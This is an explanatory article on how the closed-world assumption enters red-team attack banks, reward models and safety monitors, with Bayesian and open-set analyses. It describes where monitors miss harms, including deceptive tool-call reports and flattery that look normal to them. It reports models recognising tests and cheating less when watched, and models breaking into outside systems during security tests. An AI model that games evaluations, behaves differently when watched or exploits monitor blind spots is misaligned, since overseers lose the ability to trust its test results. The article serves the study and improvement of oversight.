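# The closed-world assumption in red-team banks, reward models and safety monitors

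## What the closed-world assumption is and where safety components can contain it

The closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever a record does not show to be true counts as false. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) explains it with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If a search finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the person searching concludes that it does not. The database therefore does not need to list the routes that the airline does not fly.

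Some of the software that protects AI systems works in a similar way. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots, build many of their tests, scoring models and filters from examples of known harm. A filter that lets a request through because it resembles no known attack treats "not known to be harmful" as "safe". Whether this is justified depends on how complete the examples are.

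### The rule and the condition it needs

Reiter's rule applies to simple positive facts, such as "teacher c teaches student B". If the program cannot prove such a fact from the database, the rule adds the fact's negation, and the program answers questions using both the database and the added negations. His example has four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B and that c teaches C. The question "Who does not teach B?" has no answer in ordinary logic, because no entry states that anyone does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d.

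The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown. Getting the same answer would then require recording every negative fact as well. In the school example, that means adding eight negative entries to the four positive ones, and Reiter noted that negative facts far outnumber positive ones in most domains. The closed-world assumption is popular because it makes these negative entries unnecessary.

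A related rule came from logic programming. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a program that infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that the inference is correct if one reads the database as complete, so that each "if" in it becomes "if and only if". Applied to a list of known harms h₁ to hₙ, the list by itself supports only this:

*x is harmful if x matches h₁, or h₂, … or hₙ.*

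The completed version is much stronger:

*x is harmful if and only if x matches h₁, or h₂, … or hₙ.*

Only the stronger version allows anyone to conclude that an input is harmless because it matched nothing.

In an example from the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a user tells a program which circuit breakers are broken, and the program assumes that all the others work. This is reasonable as long as the user would have reported any broken breaker. If the user never checked breaker 2, the program still concludes that it works, but without evidence. If the user later adds "breaker 2 is broken", the program withdraws that conclusion, a pattern that logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. Similarly, adding an entry to a collection of attacks can reverse an earlier verdict on an input that was harmful all along.

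Reiter's condition for using the closed-world assumption is that "there are no gaps in our knowledge." Someone unsure whether teacher a teaches student C may not use it for that pair. Let H be everything harmful and L the part of H that is on the list. The assumption treats every input outside L as harmless, so its mistakes are exactly the members of H that L leaves out. With a flight timetable, it makes few or no such mistakes, because the airline decides which flights exist and publishes the list itself. No one has that control over harms. Attackers also have a reason to look for whatever the list omits, and Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe new variants of attacks on language models as appearing almost daily.

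Incomplete knowledge can even make the rule produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that a or b has some property, but not which. Neither can be proved to have it, so the rule concludes that neither does, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, those that contain no such either-or statements. A security team has the same problem if it knows that an attack got through in one of two sessions but not which. If it cleared each session for lack of proof, it would dismiss an attack it knows happened. One remedy in database theory is a partial closed world, in which the designer declares some parts of the database complete and leaves the rest open.

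### Banks of known attacks

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. A red-team bank, or attack bank, is a stored collection of known attacks or failures. The meaning of "passing" a bank depends on how the developer uses it.

A developer can use the stored prompts to test a model by counting its unsafe responses. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, built for MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It used 43,090 prompts generated from templates, which covered seven of the group's 13 hazard categories. All the prompts were single-turn and in English, and none included the tricks a skilled attacker would use. A model earned the grade "low risk" in a category if no more than 0.1% of its responses were unsafe, and its overall grade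 was its worst category grade. None of the 13 models tested reached "low risk" overall.

This was a trial version, which the group said nobody should use to judge real systems. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that a good result does not mean that a model is safe, only that the test has not identified weaknesses. That is an open-world reading of the bank. A buyer or regulator who treats the grade as proof of safety makes the closed-world assumption. The assumption also enters, less obviously, through the scoring. The group used a classifier, LlamaGuard, to decide which responses were unsafe, so a harmful response of a kind that LlamaGuard did not recognise counted as safe.

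*AILuminate* (2025), which introduced version 1.0 of the benchmark, lists ways the test could mislead its users. One is that the distribution of real requests may differ substantially from that of the benchmark's prompts. The listed remedy is to compare the test prompts with prompts from a live system and publish the differences, but MLCommons had not adopted it.

Developers also use banks as training data. They label the stored attacks "unsafe", add ordinary conversations labelled "safe" and train a classifier to tell them apart. This classifier is a guard model, one of the monitors described below. It can recognise attacks that are not in the bank, as long as they share features with the stored ones.

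The component most like Reiter's database is a bank used as a matcher, where software compares each new input with the stored entries. One example is the system of Chang and colleagues, which first finds the three stored attack prompts most similar to the new prompt and computes a similarity score from them. If the score is too low to flag the prompt, a second tool compares the prompt with written summaries of known attack strategies, which lets the system catch new wordings of an old idea. If neither tool flags the prompt, it goes to the language model, and the system compares the model's response with stored examples of bad responses to decide whether to block it.

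A pass here means "no close match in the bank", so detection depends on what the bank contains. When Chang and colleagues ran the system without filling its stores first, it detected 3.3% of attacks. After it had processed an average of 90 attack prompts and stored the ones it had missed, it detected 80%. With full stores, it detected 93.9% of attacks on one of the language models it was protecting, against 72.0% for the best competing filter. These are good results for attacks related to what the stores contain, but the initial 3.3% shows that the system lets prompts through by default.

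The system keeps learning while in use, but only from some of its mistakes. When the prompt check misses an attack and the response check catches it, the software saves the prompt as a candidate for the bank. It does not save attacks that both checks miss.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use it mainly to train chatbots, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the usual method. Developers first train the language model on demonstrations of good answers. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train the reward model to reproduce those choices. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. Some developers have another AI system make the comparisons.

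The standard way to learn scores from choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)].

Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the model with this formula on pairs that people had judged. It treats the number as a proxy for the quality of a response.

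The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 0 imply that people prefer the first response about 88% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 100. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no value reserved for "harmful" or for "unlike anything in the comparisons". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device, and recommends judging it by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and its downstream effects. Pairs held back from the same collection are a limited check, though, since they tend to contain the same kinds of response as the training pairs.

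A reward model also has no pass mark, so a response passes by outscoring the alternatives. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models this way with N = 8. In training, a high score affects more than one answer, because the language model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well.

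A reward model contains no list of flaws, but the comparisons it is trained on serve as one. If no pair in the data contained a response with an invented legal citation, nothing in training required the score to fall when a citation is invented. The reward model will still score such a response, because, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes, developers train it on pairs but use it to assign a number to any response. The score may happen to be low, but if it is high and the developer acts on it as on any other score, the developer has in effect made a closed-world assumption that every flaw that matters was present in the comparisons.

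### Monitors

A monitor watches a system in use and flags inputs, responses or actions for blocking or review. The two main designs start from different data.

Developers train a guard model on examples labelled safe and unsafe. *RSafe* (2025) formally defines the guard model's task. The guard model receives a fixed set of safety policies and a text, either a user's prompt or the response to it, and labels the text "safe" or "unsafe". The system blocks text labelled "unsafe" and lets the rest through. A pass means that the guard model found no violation of the listed policies.

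Many guard models return a probability of harm, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags a conversation. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is very informative without the other. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) fixed the threshold so that its monitors flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, about 22 out of 2,160, and then measured recall. At a 1% false positive rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false flags a day to deal with.

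Recall also depends on which harms the evaluator counts. One of the guard models that Feng and colleagues trained caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kind it had trained on. It caught only 0.6% of conversations in which an assistant tried to use an outside program, such as a to-do list, and told the user that all was well even though the call had failed or the program did not exist. In the training data, program calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were labeled "safe", so the model had apparently learned that conversations with program calls are safe.

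Such inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which a component was trained or calibrated. Whether an input is OOD depends on the component, so the same conversation can be familiar to one monitor and OOD for another. Outsiders find it hard to tell which inputs are OOD for commercial guard models, because developers train these models on very large collections of safety data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors and deliberately left certain failures out of the training data.

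*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) uses "closed-world assumption" in a sense common in machine learning, that every input belongs to one of a fixed number of classes. It explains that a classifier built on this assumption divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including vast regions where it had no examples, and can give confident wrong answers there. Open space risk measures how much of the region assigned to a label lies far from any example of that label. With two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", the boundary has to run somewhere through the unknown region, and its position depends on the training data and the network. Nothing in the mathematics forces an unfamiliar conversation onto the "safe" side. The result also depends on the threshold, because an operator who sets it high to avoid false alarms lets through everything that the guard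 model does not score as clearly harmful.

An anomaly monitor starts from the other side. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of harm. Feng and colleagues tested two simple versions, both built from safe conversations. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a language model on the safe conversations and treated a text that it predicted poorly as unusual. The other looks inside the network, at the list of numbers (activations) that it computes for a conversation. They worked out the average μ of these lists over the safe conversations and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. For a new conversation with activations h, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance,

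d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

which is large when h lies far from the average in a direction in which safe conversations rarely vary. Passing an anomaly monitor means "close enough to normal".

### Two forms of the assumption

Letting an input through can be justified by assuming either that our list includes every kind of harm or that everything that looks normal is harmless. Matchers and guard models generally rely on the first assumption, as does anyone who takes a benchmark grade as proof of safety. Reward models rely on a version of it, with comparisons in place of the list. Anomaly monitors have no list of harms, so they don't need the first assumption, but they can still depend on the second.

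For idealised monitors, one working purely from known harms and the other purely from normality, the verdicts come out as follows.

| Input | Passes anything that matches no known harm | Passes anything that looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted harm, unusual in appearance | Passes | Flagged |
| Unlisted harm, ordinary in appearance | Passes | Passes |
| Listed harm, ordinary in appearance | Flagged | Passes |
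| Harmless, unusual in appearance | Passes | Flagged |

Harms can look ordinary for technical reasons as well as by design. Perplexity, as Feng and colleagues used it, is an average over a whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long text barely change it. This happened with the failed program calls, where the deception took up only a small part of the text. Distances between activations have a different weakness. A network can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, and Feng and colleagues found that conversations full of extreme flattery produced activations much like those of familiar conversations, so the monitor scored them as fairly normal.

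The bottom row of the table shows the drawback of an anomaly monitor. People do unusual but harmless things all the time, and the monitor flags them. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers check such cases and add the benign ones to the data that define normality. This reduces false alarms, but it also widens the range of cases that the monitor passes. Each addition makes a small closed-world assumption that whatever lies close to the checked case is harmless too.

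### The test question

You can find the assumption in any of these components by checking what result the component gives for an input unlike anything in its data.

By design, a matcher lets an unfamiliar input through if it matches no stored pattern. An anomaly monitor should flag the input if its distance measure detects the difference. The response of a guard model or reward model is harder to predict, because the design fixes only the possible outputs, a label or a number. Experiments are needed to find out which output an unfamiliar input gets, and the result can vary with the kind of unfamiliarity.

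*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, argues that a model should signal "I don't know" when it receives a request it cannot handle, and that most models used in practice cannot do this. Even when a component can, someone has to decide what the system does next. It could refuse the input or send it to a person. If it only logs the uncertainty and lets the input through, the next step in the system still relies on the closed-world assumption.

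## When finding no harm is evidence of safety

Looking for harm and finding none is often a good reason to believe that a system is safe. Regulators approve drugs partly because trials turned up no serious side effects, and a developer can defend letting an unflagged request through in the same way. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find harm if there was any.

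### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let h be the probability that a conversation is harmful before any check, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. After a pass, the probability of harm is

P(harm | pass) = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

If a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% screens 1,000 conversations, 200 of which are harmful, it flags 8 of the 800 harmless ones and passes the other 792. (The 20% harm rate is deliberately high to keep the arithmetic simple.) If its recall is 90%, it also passes 20 harmful conversations, so about 2.5% of the passes (20 of 812) are harmful. If its recall is 40%, it passes 120 harmful ones, and the share rises to about 13% (120 of 912).

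| Recall | Harmful conversations that pass | Probability of harm after a pass | Probability of harm after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 96% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.5% | 96% |
| 40% | 120 | 13% | 91% |
| 1% | 198 | 20% | 20% |

With perfect recall, a pass proves safety. Reiter's rule was made for this case, in which the record has no gaps. At 1% recall, the monitor flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so a pass leaves the probability unchanged at 20%. The guard model from Feng and colleagues was in roughly this position with deceptive reports about failed program calls, almost all of which it missed. A pass from it was no evidence against those reports, though it was good evidence against familiar harms.

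An operator who reviews only the flags will have trouble noticing low recall. When recall drops from 90% to 40%, the share of flags that are correct falls only from 96% to 91%, while the share of passes that are harmful rises more than fivefold.

The probability of harm after a pass can also be low simply because harm was rare to begin with. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then 99.99% of conversations are safe without any monitor. The effect of the check itself is the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of harm, (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. This factor is about 0.10 at 90% recall and 0.61 at 40%.

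The closed-world assumption replaces whatever probability of harm is left with zero. This may be a sensible shortcut when 2.5% is left and a mistake would do little damage. But someone who really gave harm a probability of zero could never learn otherwise, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Under Reiter's rule, however, a new entry can overturn an earlier conclusion.

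### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call this kind of inference an argument from ignorance, and since John Locke they have mostly treated it as a fallacy. A textbook example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued instead that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

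Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compared the claim about ghosts with a more reasonable one, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The drug claim is convincing if someone ran tests that would have revealed toxic effects. They applied Bayes' rule as above to work out when a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. For someone who starts out 50% confident of harm, this happens whenever the test is better at clearing harmless cases than at catching harmful ones, provided that it does better than chance overall. Monitors tuned to raise few false alarms usually meet both conditions. With a 1% false positive rate and 40% recall, a flag raises that person's confidence in harm from 50% to 98%, but a pass raises their confidence in safety from 50% to only 62%.

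People seem to reason in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The source's reliability mattered much more: good sources averaged 5.58 and poor ones 3.21. The ratings show only how people judge such arguments, and the case that they judge them well depends on the mathematics.

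Epistemic closure, the degree to which a source would contain a fact if the fact were true, connects this work to databases. Hahn and colleagues linked it explicitly to the closed-world assumption and to Clark's negation as failure. In their example, someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it means he is coming if everyone has replied. Confidence that he is coming should rise as more replies come in. The closed-world assumption is the special case in which closure is complete.

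Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed the general theory, in which the strength of an argument from ignorance depends on its content. The formal version separates three outcomes of a search: it can find evidence for a claim, find evidence against it, or find nothing. Writing n for "nothing", the probability of harm after an empty search is

P(harm | n) = P(harm) × P(n | harm) / P(n).

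Finding no harm lowers the probability of harm only if that result is less likely when harm exists than when it doesn't. A search for Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to detect, fails this test because astronomers would see nothing whether or not the teapot was there.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this with a reference letter. Students read a university application from a would-be mathematician, then a reference that mentioned only his punctuality and smart appearance. Their opinion of him fell when the letter came from his maths teacher, because the teacher would have known about any talent and had good reason to mention it. The same letter had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term.

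If a team spent a month trying to make a model misuse outside programs and reports no misuse, that is evidence that the model is unlikely to misuse them. The trial benchmark from MLCommons used only single-turn prompts in English, so a finding of no harm on that benchmark is little evidence of safety in long Hindi conversations.

A search can be informative without covering everything. Harris and colleagues point out that someone who has checked the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly sure that a sock is lost without searching the whole house. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the missing item was to be in the places searched. Most people know where a sock is likely to be, but a developer looking for unknown kinds of harm has a much poorer idea of where to look.

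Some arguments from ignorance are rules about what to do. A criminal court that acquits for lack of proof applies a rule about who must prove what, without showing that the defendant is innocent. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some such arguments are reasonable even when nobody could expect the truth to have been discovered. An operator can likewise let unflagged requests through as a policy, without believing that they are all safe. The operator needs to justify that policy by how bad each kind of mistake would be, because a clean record alone is not enough.

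### How many clean tests are enough

Developers often don't know the prior or the recall, but they know how many tests they ran and that none failed. They can use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. After n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. So if the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 0.15%.

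A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent. The MLCommons group generated its prompts from templates, and prompts from the same template may well succeed or fail together. If they always do, 3,000 prompts from 100 templates count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%.

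The bound also depends on the grader, the software that scores the responses. If it detects only 40% of failures, a clean run of n tests limits the rate of *detected* failures to 3/n and the rate of all failures to 3/(0.4n), which is 0.25% for 3,000 tests. This assumes that somebody has measured the grader's recall on the kinds of failure that occur. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of clean tests can limit the rate of that kind.

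### Estimating what a search has yet to find

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but a red team also wants to know whether there are kinds of attack it has not seen yet. Good–Turing estimation can help with this. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, repeats the statistician I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

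Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts, sorts the attacks it finds into families, and sees that 12 of the families turned up exactly once. The estimated probability that the next attempt reveals a new family is the number of these one-off families, f₁, divided by the number of attempts:

U = f₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

This works because the next attempt is in much the same position as any of the 1,000 attempts would have been if it had come last. An attempt that came last would have revealed a new family only if no other attempt belonged to that family, which is true of exactly 12 attempts. The next attempt therefore has about a 12 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new family.

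The formula does not use the total number of families. A team that found 200 families, each several times, should expect fewer new families from its next attempts than a team that found 15 families, 12 of them only once.

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see what breaks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that testing resembles ecology because both involve discovering species. In testing, a "species" can be a stretch of code that an input reaches or an error that it triggers. If a fuzzer has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new species and the chance of a new error cannot exceed the chance of anything new. Harmless discoveries therefore help testers estimate the risk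 of errors. If inputs keep reaching new code, finding no errors is still weak evidence of safety.

A red team could use this method directly by recording new kinds of model behaviour as well as successful attacks. However, people repeat what worked and copy each other, which makes one-off finds rarer and the estimate too low. A fuzzer can avoid this by generating inputs with a fixed random process. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its attacks. If the team groups the 12 one-off attacks into three families of four, the estimate drops from 1.2% to zero, although the model is no less vulnerable.

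### A different attacker, a stronger searcher

Both tools predict what will happen if the same kind of testing continues, but a new attacker may do something different. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and the monitor the same and changed only the simulated attacker. The share of harmful attempts that the monitor missed ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%. With the 20% prior and 1% false positive rate used above, the probability of harm after a pass would be about 0.1% in the best case and 5% in the worst. The recall figure in Bayes' rule therefore describes a monitor and an attacker together, and readers need a description of the attacker to interpret it.

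A stronger searcher can find a flaw that years of review missed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. It was a candidate in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST for schemes that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack halves the effective key size. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

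The two years of review were still some evidence of safety, because reviewers do find such flaws. In an earlier NIST contest, they showed several candidates to be insecure, including SIKE, which a laptop could break in an hour. But their recall for this flaw was lower than two years of work might suggest, even though earlier research had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible. That research hadn't settled whether HAWK contained such a symmetry that an attacker could find. One of the AI agents on the project dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. We can't estimate how often experts miss flaws in general from this case, since HAWK is a well-known example precisely because somebody found the flaw. It does show that a clean record can become weaker evidence of safety when better searchers arrive.

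The same project also produced a null result that was almost worthless as evidence, because the model had barely tried. Anthropic asked it to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. During the first runs, the model wrote that it "found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher pressed it several times to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a seven-round version of the ten-round cipher that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher is unaffected.

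One way to test a search is to check that it finds known cases. Anthropic had a chance to do this in 2026, after its models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

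The scan found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan with 47% recall would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the result rules out only a recall below about 47%. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and the scan may be better or worse at spotting incidents that look different.

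### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. It fails if the model can tell it is being tested and adjusts its behavior. A model that would misbehave in use, but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, produces the same clean record as a model that never misbehaves. In the notation above, P(n | harm) then equals P(n | no harm), so the clean record is no more evidence of safety than failing to see Russell's teapot is evidence that it doesn't exist.

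This problem affects real evaluations that found no harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed instances. In a related evaluation of later models, AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and called for more research on detecting and reducing models' awareness that they are being tested.

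Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

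A model can recognize a possible test without changing its behavior, and some research suggests that this is common. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a noticeable change in compliance with requests depending on the apparent setting, and another in which verbalized awareness of being tested had little effect on behavior.

Other results suggest that awareness of being tested does reduce misbehaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert misbehaviour more frequent, and adding reasoning about being tested made it less frequent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It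 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if the change between versions is real, older reassuring studies may not apply to newer models.

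Suppose a model misbehaves five times as often in use as in tests, roughly the ratio of 34% to 7%. (Both figures come from tests, so the ratio is only an illustration.) Then 3,000 tests with no failures put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in tests, but 0.5% in use. Three million such tests would lower both bounds, but we can calculate the bound for use only if we know the ratio, and more tests of the same kind don't reveal it. To estimate the ratio, someone has to compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, as OpenAI and Apollo did.

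cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that developers publish too little of this. Anthropic reported that test awareness was linked to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that, a reader can't tell how much to discount the audit's clean results.

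## How open-set recognition measures the risk in unfamiliar inputs

A system will receive some inputs that resemble none of the tests it has passed, however many there were. Computer vision researchers study this problem as open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort inputs into known classes and reject those that belong to none of them. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the task for the first time. The definition includes open space risk, a measure of how far a label extends beyond the examples that support it.

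### Known and unknown classes

In one example, a classifier has to recognise dogs. Its training data contain pictures of dogs, frogs and birds, but in use it may also receive a picture of a raccoon. An ordinary classifier labels the picture "dog" or "not a dog" depending on which side of a boundary it falls, and it learned that boundary without any pictures of raccoons.

In this example, frogs and birds are what Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) call "known unknowns" in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, because the developer has examples of them but doesn't need to tell them apart. Raccoons are "unknown unknowns". A developer can always add more known unknowns, for instance by training the classifier on an "other" class. But as Bendale and Boult (2016) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a dog.

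Scheirer and colleagues used a quantity called openness to describe how incomplete the training classes are:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes)].

Target classes are those the classifier has to recognise, and test classes are all those that appear in use. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10 families of attack and wants it to recognise those 10, but attackers use 40 families, including the original 10. Openness is then 1 − √(20/50), or about 37%. If attackers used 80 families, it would be about 53%. If they used 40 and the developer had trained the classifier on all 40 and wanted it to recognise them all, openness would be zero.

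Geng and colleagues found a flaw in the formula. With 10 training classes, 3 target classes and 15 test classes, it gives about −5%. Their corrected version replaces the number of target classes with the number of training classes and gives 11%. In the attack example, both versions give 37%.

Some methods use openness to decide which inputs to reject. Geng and colleagues describe a classifier called W-SVM, whose designers recommend a rejection threshold of half the openness, or about 0.18 in the attack example. But a developer can't calculate this threshold without knowing how many families attackers will use. The threshold also depends on how the developer sorts attacks into families, as does the Good–Turing estimate.

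The number of unknown classes may matter less than how similar they are to the known ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained image classifiers on 1,000 classes and tested them on unseen ones. Increasing the number of unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced performance by about 0.6%, whereas choosing unseen classes closer in meaning to the training classes reduced it by 5–6%. This suggests that one new attack family that looks like ordinary use could be a bigger problem than several strange ones.

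### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known examples "open space". Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier assigns a certain label and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk of that label is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The top of the fraction is the volume of open space that gets the label. The bottom is the volume of everything that gets it.

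The measure was developed for images, and applying it to the label "safe" is a new use. In a hypothetical example, a single number between −100 and 100 describes each input. The safe training examples fill the range from −10 to 10, and the known attacks fill the range from 20 to 30. For simplicity, everything outside −10 to 10 counts as far from the safe examples.

| Rule | Inputs labelled "safe" | Length of that region | Part far from safe examples | Open space risk of "safe" |
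|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold halfway between the groups | Below 15 | 115 | 95 | 95/115 ≈ 83% |
| Attack matcher | Everything except 20 to 30 | 190 | 170 | 170/190 ≈ 89% |
| Accept only the familiar | −10 to 10 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The threshold and the matcher both classify the training data correctly, but both also label an input at −80 safe, although the nearest example of any kind is 70 units away. They differ in their open space risk for the label "attack". The matcher's risk is zero because it flags only the stretch that known attacks fill, but it labels every other input safe, however unfamiliar. The threshold flags everything from 15 to 100, so its risk is 75/85, or 88%.

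These percentages depend on what counts as "far". If inputs within 5 units of a safe example count as near, the threshold's risk falls to 85/115 (74%) and the matcher's to 160/190 (84%). The percentages also measure volume, not the probability of harm. If nobody ever sends an input below −20, the threshold's behaviour there does no harm. Scheirer and colleagues justified weighting all open space equally by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour one. They called their formula only one theoretical possibility, since it ignores how common each class is and how serious each mistake is. Equal weighting describes ordinary users poorly, because they mostly send ordinary requests, but it is more reasonable for attackers, who may try any part of the space.

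A rule with zero open space risk can still misclassify inputs. The rule that accepts only inputs from −10 to 10 passes a harmful input at 5 and rejects a harmless one at 12.

### Why a linear classifier claims half of space

A linear classifier splits space with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far away it lies. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, call the result "over-occupied space". Each class gets more space than its examples need, which helps the classifier with new examples of known classes, but unknown inputs that land in the extra space also get a known label.

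Scheirer and colleagues calculated how large the extra room is. Draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a larger one of radius R around the same centre, and count everything between them as open space. If the boundary cuts both balls in half, the open space risk of one side is

1 − (r/R)^d,

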